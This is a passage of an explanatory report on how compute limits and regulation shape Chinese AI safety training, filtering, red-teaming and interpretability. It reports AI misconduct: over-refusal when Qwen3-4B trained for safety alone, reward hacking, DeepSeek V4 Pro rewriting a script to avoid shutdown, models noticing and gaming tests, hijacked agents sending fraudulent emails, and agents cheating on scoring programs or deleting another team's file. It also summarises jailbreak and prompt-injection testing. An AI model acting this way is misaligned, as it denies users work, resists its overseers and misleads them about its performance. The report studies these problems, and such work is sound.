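| Oct 2026 | Apertus, Switzerland | Apertus 1.5 8B | 8 | Online RL, online DPO, charter training | Under 1,200 chip-hours for online DPO; 256 for charter training |
| Oct 2026 | Apertus, Switzerland | Apertus 1.5 70B | 70 | Online RL, offline DPO, online DPO | Under 7,000 chip-hours for online DPO |

Only three of these models had no online training after SFT. Their developers were one of the world's richest technology companies, a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi and a Russian bank under sanctions. All three developers had added online RL by July 2026.

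Sber was under sanctions both before and after that change, so legal restrictions don't explain it, though they may have delayed it. Sber added online RL to its largest model about 18 months after DeepSeek published R1. But the Swiss team, which could buy chips freely, was even later. It released its first Apertus models in September 2025 without RL on checkable answers and added that stage only in October 2026. Teams still learning to train large models may adopt new methods late with or without sanctions.

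Total compute is an equally poor guide to the choice of method. Meta had enough chips for almost any kind of post-training and chose DPO, while Gnani ran GRPO on a few hundred chip-hours. Limited compute may matter more earlier, when a developer decides whether to train a model from scratch. Gnani, Sarvam and the makers of K2 Think all started from someone else's model, so they could use the compute they had for post-training.

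Model size affected how much online training the Swiss team did, but it doesn't distinguish the developers that used online training from those that used offline training. Both GigaChat 3.1 models went through DPO alone, despite a seventyfold difference in total parameters.

A model's release date and intended task fit the cases better. Llama 3 came out before OpenAI and DeepSeek had shown how much online RL could improve reasoning, and every model in the table built mainly for reasoning went through online RL. The later models without it, Falcon-H1 and GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, were general assistants. The task does not fully explain the choice either, since Sber used online RL for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, which answers without long reasoning. The Chinese companies followed a similar path from DPO to online RL, which suggests that they were responding to the same published results as everyone else.

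The table covers 14 models from ten developers in seven countries, and Sber is the only developer in it under sanctions comparable to those on China. Later models have also had better open-source software for RL, stronger open models to use as judges and more efficient designs. Sber changed the size, design and training method together between its last two Ultra models. With so few cases, nobody can work out how much each change contributed.

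The comparison rules out a strong version of the scarcity view, in which sanctions or a small budget force a developer to rely on offline preference training. It provides much less evidence about a weaker version, in which developers with few chips use the same methods on a smaller scale. The Swiss team disclosed that it generated fewer answers for its larger model because of the cost. Sber has published no such figures, so outsiders could not tell if it had cut back more.

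## How Chinese developers train models to be safe

Chinese developers rarely describe their safety training in detail. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have each done so for at least one model, and all three used online reinforcement learning. They also used methods that need less computing power, such as filters that check a model's answers, and Chinese law gives companies good reason to rely on such methods.

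### Where the safety score comes from

Each of the three developers first trained a model to judge safety, then used it to score answers during online RL. For R1, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts, each with a model-written answer labeled "safe" or "unsafe". *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the resulting reward model scores one answer at a time, based on both the reasoning and the final answer, since harmful content can appear in either. The separate reward model for helpfulness scores only the final answer.

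DeepSeek disclosed this eight months after it released R1, in the September 2025 *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek took some of the scores in the paper's safety comparison from an independent website in April, so it finished at least part of that comparison after the release.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes judge models from Alibaba that anyone can download. They have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and label a prompt or an answer as safe, unsafe or controversial. Alibaba trained them with supervised fine-tuning on 1.19 million examples. If people had not labelled an example, Alibaba combined labels from several Qwen models by voting. To find controversial examples, Alibaba split the data in two and trained a strict and a lenient model on each half. It then used each pair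 of models to label the other half, and marked an example as controversial if the two models disagreed.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory used several judges to train a model that works with both text and images. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a safety judge with 7 billion parameters, trained with SFT on 45,000 of the laboratory's own examples, public safety data and 20,000 ordinary questions. Annotators sorted answers into six groups that separated justified refusals from unnecessary ones. The laboratory also used GRPO on 80,000 examples to train a judge with 72 billion parameters that assesses whether an answer respects ethical values.

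### Keeping the model from refusing everything

A model can get a perfect safety score by refusing almost every request. This happened when Alibaba used Qwen3Guard to train Qwen3-4B, a small model that can answer with or without long reasoning. Alibaba used a form of online RL related to GRPO, on about 20,000 prompts that the model had answered safely on some attempts but not others before this training. At first, an answer scored 1 if Qwen3Guard judged both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. When the model answered without long reasoning, its share of safe answers rose from 64.7% to 100%, according to WildGuard, a separate judge. Its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%.

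Alibaba then added a helpfulness score $h$ from another reward model:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10, h) & \text{if the reasoning or answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5, h) & \text{if the model refuses} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If $h$ is 3, a safe answer keeps its 3 points, a refusal gets −5 and an unsafe answer gets −10. The model therefore scores higher for refusing than for doing harm, and higher still for a safe, useful answer. With this reward, 98.1% of the answers were safe and the refusal rate fell to 5.3%. A larger Qwen model, which was a stricter judge, rated 86.5% of the answers safe, up from 47.5% before training. The training also lowered the model's score on hard science questions from 55.9% to 51.2% when it reasoned at length.

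Other researchers can use Qwen3Guard instead of building their own judge. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses it to score a model that looks up safety rules before answering. A safe response to a harmful prompt earns 1.5 points. For a prompt that is only sensitive, a safe response earns 0.5 points and answering earns another 1, so a refusal gets a third of the available points. Another Qwen model checks whether the trained model invented a rule it claimed to have looked up, and reduces the reward to zero if it did.

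### How much compute the safety training needed

Safety was a small part of R1's training. About 8% of the questions DeepSeek prepared for RL, or 12,000, tested whether the model would avoid harm. In the final RL stage, DeepSeek used the rewards for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. If each step still used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, those 400 steps covered about 205,000 answers on all subjects. Even if every question had been about safety and every answer had been 2,000 tokens long, those steps would have taken only about 200 chip-hours by the earlier estimate for GRPO, or 0.5% of the 41,000 chip-hours DeepSeek spent on R1's post-training.

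DeepSeek stopped at 400 steps because it found that more training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without giving better answers. The limit wasn't meant to save chips, and a company with ten times as many would have faced the same problem, although it could have run more experiments to solve it.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory did save computing power on one part of its safety training, which was meant to help its model withstand jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). Some developers use RL to train a second model to find such prompts. The laboratory instead rewrote unsafe questions automatically, replacing words with synonyms and rearranging sentences, thereby "avoiding the cost of adversarial search". It still used online RL to train its model on the rewritten questions.

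The laboratory also found that a model tended to lose its safe behaviour if later training concentrated on harder tasks. It therefore began with SFT on long reasoning, used RL to improve general ability, and only then trained safety, values and general ability together. Two further rounds of RL taught the model to reason more briefly and to search for information.

The results in the table come from the developers' own tests, which differ too much for a ranking.

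| Model | Data used to train the safety judge | Training on the judge's scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 106,000 labelled prompts | Online RL | 25.2% of answers unsafe without a filter |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning at length | 1.19 million examples | Online RL | Safe answers rose from 59.0% to 97.4% |
| SafeWork-R1 | 45,000 examples, public safety data and 20,000 ordinary questions | Online RL | Average safety score rose from 63.4% to 89.2% |

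R1's safety training looks the least successful of the three. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same pre-trained model, yet V3 gave unsafe answers to only 17.6% of the same questions. R1's extra training in reasoning may have weakened its safety, but DeepSeek doesn't report how R1 would have done without the safety reward, so outside researchers can't separate the effect of the reasoning training from that of the safety reward.

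Under jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, 90.2% of SafeWork-R1's answers were harmless, compared with 60.6% for the Alibaba model from which the laboratory started. This comparison may overstate the gain, because the safety judge that scored the answers had also supplied rewards during training, and a model can learn to score well with a particular judge without becoming safer. When people at the laboratory read some of the conversations, they found harmful content to which the judge had not given high harm scores. The average in the table is better evidence because it comes from public tests.

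Alibaba's Qwen3-4B is hundreds of times smaller than the largest Chinese models, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's SafeWork-R1 is a research model, so neither is a flagship commercial product. *DeepSeek-V4*, the report on DeepSeek's 2026 flagship, puts much less emphasis on safety. Its contents list has evaluation sections on standard benchmarks, Chinese writing, search, office work and coding, but none on safety. None of the specialist models that DeepSeek names is for safety, but it trained others that it doesn't name, and these may have covered safety.

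### Filters and removed data

A company can also make its service safer without changing the model. DeepSeek's public service compares each user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with 11 safety rules and uses V3's assessment to decide whether to withdraw the answer. The rules cover violence, privacy and medical advice, but they also require answers to comply with local policies and forbid teaching users to bypass network restrictions.

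DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this filter on 1,120 questions in Chinese and English. It then combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak prompts. DeepSeek used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the responses.

| Test | Unsafe | Refused | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording, no filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| Ordinary wording, with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| Jailbreaks, no filter | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
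| Jailbreaks, with filter | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

The filter stopped most unsafe answers, but it replaced them with refusals and also blocked some safe answers. It needs no training, but V3 has to read every conversation that the keyword list flags, so the computing power it uses grows with the number of users. A more important weakness is that the filter isn't included with R1's open weights. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model that failed 85.9% of the jailbreak tests, and DeepSeek can only recommend that they add their own filter.

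Alibaba's smallest Qwen3Guard model has 0.6 billion parameters, so it needs far less computing power than V3 to check an answer. Another version labels each token as the main model writes it, so a service can stop a harmful answer partway through. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has released AgentDoG, a set of models with 4 to 8 billion parameters that flag agents' unsafe actions and explain what went wrong, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a 2026 newsletter by Concordia AI.

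Removing dangerous material before training has an advantage over filters, because the change stays with the model when other people download it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Moonshot did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company left out material on cyberattacks, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. A model that is good at finding and fixing bugs probably already has much of what an attacker needs. K3.1 Pro is also built on Kimi K3, so the removal can't have affected anything K3 had learned about attacks in pre-training.

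Leaving out data takes little computing power, since a company only has to find the material and then has less text to train on. The main drawback is that it can make the product worse. Moonshot sells K3.1 Pro partly for its coding ability, and a model that knows less about attacks may also be less useful to people who defend computer systems. Moonshot accepted a lower score for the sake of safety, despite its well-documented shortage of chips.

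### What Chinese law requires

Since 2023, any company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public has had to register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) calls registration "a survival condition", because a company can't legally operate in the Chinese market without it. By the end of 2025, companies had registered 748 services. Another 435 applications that use registered models had gone through a separate filing process.

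An application includes a safety assessment of more than 100 pages, which the company writes itself. It must document where the training data came from, how the model performs on content tests and what the company will do if the model produces forbidden content. The tests cover 31 risks in five categories. Sun points out that Chinese censors review a film or a book only when it is finished, whereas the AI rules also cover how a company makes its product.

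TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set pass rates for these tests in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024). A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering all the risks, and at least 90% of the answers to a random sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and may refuse no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system and history, so a company can't block those subjects entirely. The document also calls for a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

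China expanded its AI rules in 2026. A revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January, brought AI into national legislation for the first time. Sun reports that companies that fail or skip registration face fines, suspension or removal from app stores. Concordia AI's newsletter describes two further sets of rules from April. One requires companies, universities and research institutes to have ethics committees that review AI projects before they begin, with a second review by experts for some high-risk projects. The other, which took effect in July, covers AI companions and bans virtual partners for minors. An earlier draft would have required a person to take over a conversation if a user seemed suicidal. The final version instead requires "necessary intervention measures" and a call to a guardian or emergency contact, which are easier for companies to provide.

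None of these rules prescribes a training method. They apply to services, not model weights, so a company can meet the content targets with SFT, online RL, a filter or any combination of them.

### How fixed targets affect the choice of method

Suppose a company's model gives acceptable answers to 80% of the test questions and the pass mark is 90%. The company could set up online RL with a safety judge, which takes weeks of engineering and may make the model worse at other things. It could instead write a few thousand example answers on the 31 risks and use them for SFT, or put a filter in front of the model. Any of these might bring the service above 90%, and the regulator gives no extra credit for 99%. The company would probably choose whichever is quickest and least likely to cause new problems, even if it had plenty of chips.

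DeepSeek's filter raised the share of R1's responses in the ordinary test that were either safe answers or refusals from 74.8% to 91.5%. If these had been the official questions, R1 would have failed without the filter and passed with it. This is only an illustration, because DeepSeek wrote its own questions and used its own standards. The filter combines a keyword list with a model that checks content, and both suit the Chinese requirements well.

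A model can most easily meet a target that counts only unsafe answers by refusing questions, as Alibaba's first experiment with Qwen3-4B showed. The 5% limit on unnecessary refusals is meant to prevent this, but it applies only to the questions a company has to test. A company could train its model to answer those and still let it refuse many other harmless questions.

Content rules also influence which dangers developers measure. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, defined as false information about the government, historical events or public figures. Alibaba tested several filters on its own set of such prompts in Chinese. Its largest model scored 88.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 19.8 for Meta's Llama Guard 3. A Chinese company therefore can't rely on a foreign filter to meet the rules, and developers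 who build a Chinese one have less time for risks that the rules don't mention. Official testing has sometimes narrowed too. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, published a safety benchmark in 2024 that covered whether models seek power. Its update for early 2025 reported only on models making up facts, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

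Sun argues that US export controls make Chinese companies even more responsive to the state's priorities. As foreign chips become scarce, companies depend more on domestic ones, which local governments subsidise more generously. One development zone in Beijing refunds 40% of computing costs for companies that use domestic chips and 30% for those that don't. If Sun is right, a shortage of chips could affect what Chinese models learn to refuse without affecting how developers train them. But these subsidies depend on where the chips are made, not on a model's answers, and companies have to meet the content rules to stay in business anyway. Sun gives no example of a company that changed its safety training to obtain computing power.

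Fixed targets don't explain all the safety work described here. No content rule required Alibaba to use online RL on Qwen3-4B when a filter would have been enough, and Moonshot gave up hacking ability that the published pass rates don't measure. The targets set a minimum that a company can meet with few resources, and beyond that minimum its own priorities matter more.

Regulators may soon have to test behaviour that is harder to fix with a filter. In 2026, TC260 published a report on AI agents that lists 11 threats, including data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, and proposes eight new standards. An agent can leak data through a series of steps that each look harmless, so a list of forbidden words would do little to stop it. If TC260 sets pass rates for long agent tasks, companies will have a stronger reason to use online RL for safety, even though it takes a lot of computing power on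 such tasks.

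## Whether red-teaming is limited by chips or by choice

A company with enough chips to train a leading model also has enough for most red-teaming. Testing takes a lot of computing power when it involves long agent tasks, extra training or frequent repetition. Chinese companies must pass content tests before they offer a chatbot to the public, but they largely decide for themselves what other red-teaming to do.

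### The cost of automated attacks

Automated red-teaming needs chip time for three models: the attacker, the model under test and the judge. Staff design the tests, check some of the grades and decide how to fix the weaknesses. The cost of the chip time is

$$C = n\left(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts, $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ are the tokens that the three models read and write in each attempt, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token.

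Suppose the attacking model reads 1,000 tokens of instructions and writes an attack of 1,000 tokens. The model under test reads the attack and writes 2,000 tokens, and the judge reads all 3,000 and writes 500. Each attempt uses 5,000 input tokens and 3,500 output tokens. DeepSeek charges $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026). If all three models cost that much, an attempt costs 2.1 cents and a million attempts cost about $21,000.

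MiniMax's RL for M1 cost $534,700, about 26 times as much as testing V4 Pro at DeepSeek's prices. M1 has nearly as many active parameters as V4 Pro. DeepSeek's prices probably include a profit, so the company could test its own model for less.

People cost more than chips in red-teaming. The security start-up Gray Swan holds public contests in which people try to break AI models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the contests have produced 8.5 million conversations since September 2024, and the company has paid participants over $1 million in prizes. The prizes come to about 12 cents per conversation, excluding the cost of Gray Swan's staff, which is more than five times the chip cost of an automated attempt in the example.

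### When testing becomes expensive

Agent tests use far more tokens. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had Moonshot's model attack a simulated company network ten times, using up to 100 million tokens each time. At V4 Pro's prices, 100 million tokens cost $348 if the model writes all of them. In practice, an agent mostly rereads its own earlier steps, and DeepSeek charges only 1.45 cents per million tokens for text its servers have stored. If 90% of the tokens are stored text, 8% are new input and 2% are output, a 100-million-token attempt costs about $22.

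The table compares several rounds of testing with M1's RL. The agent rows leave out grading.

| Test | Cost at V4 Pro's prices | Share of the cost of M1's RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million short attempts | $21,000 | 4% |
| 1 million short attempts on each of 20 versions | $418,000 | 78% |
| 1,000 long agent attempts, mostly rereading stored text | $22,000 | 4% |
| 1,000 long agent attempts, every token at the output price | $348,000 | 65% |

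The second row shows how repeated tests during development can add up, but a company can save chips by using smaller samples. With 10,000 attempts, it can measure a failure rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. Testing all 20 versions this way would cost about $4,200. Small samples are less useful for finding very rare failures, which may be the most dangerous.

Testers also have to keep looking for new attacks. CAISI found in early experiments on agents that a system that withstands the known attacks may still have other weaknesses. CAISI's automated system tries candidate attacks on a model until it finds some that work. With agents, each candidate requires at least one more run of the task.

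Some tests of dangerous abilities need training as well. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing, so a tester who wants to know the worst that such a model could do has to train it too. At 16 bytes per parameter, adjusting all of V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 320 H100s before counting intermediate results, and doing the same for Kimi K3 would fill 560. Adjusting a small share of the parameters takes much less memory. DeepSeek and Moonshot have enough chips for either method because they trained these models, but many outside testers don't. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), even the US government tested only versions with their refusals intact and described the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

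### Alexander and Krishnan on the cost of safety

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated that testing adds a thousandth to the cost of training an AI model. The estimate was based on the annual budgets of two non-profits that test models, which Alexander put at $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research. Alexander assumed that a company paying higher salaries would need $25 million to do the same work, and training GPT-6 was likely to cost $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI laboratories told Alexander that most of the cost of testing would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs.

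The calculation holds for OpenAI but not for a small developer, because the cost of a testing team doesn't shrink in proportion to the training budget. Alexander's $25 million is more than four times the estimated $5.6 million cost of training DeepSeek's V3. A Chinese company would probably pay lower salaries, and the V3 figure leaves out experiments, but testing would still take a larger share of a smaller company's budget. Chips for short attacks would take up little of the $25 million, which could pay for about 1.2 billion of the attempts in the example.

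Rohit Krishnan disagreed in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. Krishnan argues that a company can't separate safety work from everything else it does, because evaluators and approvals slow other people down. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, but Krishnan thinks it slows the business by far more than 2.5%. Krishnan doesn't measure the slowdown, and accepts that Facebook presumably thinks its lawyers prevent enough harm to justify it.

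Krishnan also points out that much safety work is ordinary engineering, such as making a model do what users ask, which a company would do anyway and might never record as a safety cost. Any estimate of the total, including Alexander's, is therefore uncertain. But both writers expect staff and delay to cost more than computing. Scarce chips could still make companies less willing to accept delay, since a company that has fallen behind its rivals has more to lose by postponing a release.

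### What Chinese companies test and publish

Chinese developers publish few safety results. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis found model-specific results for 31 models, and the companies had published these by launch for only nine of them. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The companies may have tested these models privately, and they have to test their public services for registration.

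Publishing an existing result takes no chips, so the low publication rate is partly due to choice or secrecy. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies made commitments that included publishing a plan for handling severe risks, which also takes no chips. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, although compliance was patchy in other countries too.

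Z.ai changed its approach within two months in 2026, while it was short of compute. When it released GLM-5.2 in June, it published no results on hacking ability, resistance to attacks or safeguards, according to CAISI. In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. It also limited the most sensitive features to vetted security partners.

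Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in China, thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a model's weights (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). The delay shows that a company with few chips can decide to test more when it sees a serious danger. The delay also advertised the model's capabilities, so safety may not have been the only motive.

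DeepSeek paid an outside organization, Concordia AI, to test its model. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (Concordia AI, 2026) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, loss of control and resistance to jailbreaks. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests for a fee agreed in advance, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings. The testers used the model over the internet, as a customer would, and compared it with its April version and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI.

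V4 Pro was safer than the April version but still vulnerable. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails, which are protections added around the model, raised its scores under attack by 18 to 47 points. The model rewrote a script to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution about the shutdown result because the model often recognised that it was in a test.

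Other testers have the same problem. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing they were being tested to noticing nearly as often as American ones. A model that behaves well because it notices the test may behave differently with real users, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal this.

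### Chinese testing bodies

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) tested more in 2025 than its update on made-up facts suggested. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the academy also tested models that write code.

CAICT published those tests in July 2025. They covered nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", its best category. It withheld the models' names in most of its results, so customers can't easily use the results to choose a safer model. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers used prompts designed to provoke it.

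For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publish results afterwards. The programme covers coding models, AI smartphones and tools for testing agents. Companies take part voluntarily and can show their certificates to customers.

Concordia AI's separate Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests Chinese and foreign models for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which describes the platform's first findings, reports that the highest risk score rose within a year by 31% for cyberattacks and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had low scores throughout. The scores of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose at first and then fell in some areas, including cyberattacks, so those companies reduced a measured risk while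 US chip controls were in force.

Later results were less encouraging. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI published its *State of AI Safety in China (2026)* report on 14 July and launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. In August, Concordia AI announced that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

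The uneven progress roughly matches official priorities. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. Those priorities may be changing, since China's AI regulator drew attention to both loss of control and biological risks in September 2026.

Chinese regulation doesn't require regular red-teaming of the most advanced models and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government", according to ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law. A company that does little red-teaming beyond the content tests is therefore probably within the law, whether or not it has spare chips.

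### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

American officials have tested several Chinese models. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI, which ran the tests, is part of NIST. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, as does the bureau that runs the chip controls.

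R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked R1-0528 agents sent fraudulent emails and gave away passwords.

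| Published | Model | What CAISI tested | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Ability, security, censorship, cost | R1-0528 answered 94% of jailbroken requests |
| Dec 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Ability, censorship | Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ability, cost | About eight months behind leading American models |
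| Jul 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Ability, security, safeguards | Withstood all public hijacking attacks but helped to develop cyberattacks |
| Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Hacking ability | Completed a simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts |

The tests don't show a steady trend, because CAISI didn't repeat its jailbreak and hijacking tests on every model. Its published results for Kimi K2 Thinking include neither. For Kimi K3, the British and American testers focused on hacking ability. K3 completed an average of 17 of the simulated attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

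GLM-5.2 is the best evidence that a Chinese developer with limited compute can build a fairly robust model. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks, which hid harmful instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. The model also resisted automated red-teaming for longer than other open-weight models, though not for as long as closed American ones. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of the ten technical tasks that involved developing attacks and stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

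Eric Hartford, who makes models with their refusals removed, called the September 2025 evaluation "a political hit piece". His main objections in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* are that outsiders can't check CAISI's private benchmarks, and that CAISI should have compared DeepSeek with other open models such as Llama and Mistral. Politics clearly affected how the government presented the results. When the Commerce Secretary announced them, he said that "American AI dominates" and called DeepSeek's models "adversary AI".

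The objections to the method are weaker. CAISI did include one open-weight American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, though a wider range would have helped separate the effect of openness from that of the developer's country. Private benchmarks are hard to check, but they prevent developers from training on the questions. V4 Pro looked roughly equal to the leading American models on the tests DeepSeek chose for its V4 report, but was about eight months behind on CAISI's tests, which included private ones.

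A more serious problem is that CAISI tested the American models with the filters their customers get, but ran GLM-5.2's downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filter Z.ai might use. This can matter a great deal, since DeepSeek's filter stopped most of R1's unsafe responses to jailbreaks. CAISI's comparison is still fair for people who download a Chinese model and run it without a filter, but it is less informative about those who use the company's website.

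Hartford takes the scarcity view, attributing DeepSeek's poor jailbreak result to lower spending on safety training: "It's a resource issue." But Hartford gives no figures for DeepSeek's spending. DeepSeek also kept R1's safety training short to avoid reward hacking, so more chips alone would not have solved the problem.

### Cheating by models from companies with plenty of chips

If poor behaviour came mainly from a lack of chips, the companies with the most chips should have consistently well-behaved models. In December 2026, Gray Swan published tests of how often 20 models cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that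 another team was still using.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

American models ranked both first and last. Google has more than enough chips to test its models thoroughly, yet their results range from 8.0% to 62.8%. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat much less than competitors"), open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot were also near the bottom, as were those from Nvidia, which makes the chips that many other developers are short of.

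This supports the priorities view, although Gray Swan measured how models behave, not how much red-teaming their developers did. A company might find a problem in testing and release the model anyway. The models also differ in age and size. Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line, so Google may have spent less on training this model, but that would have been a choice about how to use its chips.

The British government's testers found cheating in all their capability tests of leading models (UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). More capable models weren't more likely to cheat, and the researchers think the cause is how developers train and align them, CyberScoop reports. Better training can require compute, for example to run the agents that DeepSeek uses to search its training tasks for loopholes. Z.ai and Moonshot may therefore have done badly because they had less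 compute for this work, or for the same reasons as Google and Nvidia, and their scores alone don't show which.

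## Whether interpretability depends on large compute

Interpretability, which examines the signals inside a model, might catch problems that tests miss because the model behaves differently when it detects one. Interpretability methods vary widely in how much computing power they need, which complicates the scarcity view's prediction that developers with few chips will do less of this work. The least demanding methods take minutes on a single chip, while Google DeepMind's first large set of tools took roughly 55,000 chip-hours.

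All these methods start from activations, the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. In Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, each layer produces a list of 5,120 numbers for every token. Companies that sell access to closed models don't normally share activations, so outside researchers need a model's parameters and enough chips to hold them. Qwen3-32B fits on one H100 chip. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 would fill at least ten, even with its parameters stored in 4 bits each, and Kimi K3 would fill 18.

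### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is a formula that detects one concept in a model's activations. To find out whether a model registers that a statement is false, a researcher runs it on statements already labelled true or false and records an activation $x$ for each. A fitting program then looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

$$P(\text{false}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

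close to one for the false statements and close to zero for the true ones, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in DPO. For Qwen3-32B, the probe has only 5,121 adjustable numbers, and a laptop can fit them. The AI chip only has to run the model. For 10,000 texts of 500 tokens each, that takes about 16 minutes on an H100 working at a third of its top speed.

Steering vectors take just as little compute. To make a model refuse more often, for example, a researcher averages its activations on prompts it refuses, subtracts its average activations on prompts it answers, and adds a multiple of the difference to its activations while it writes.

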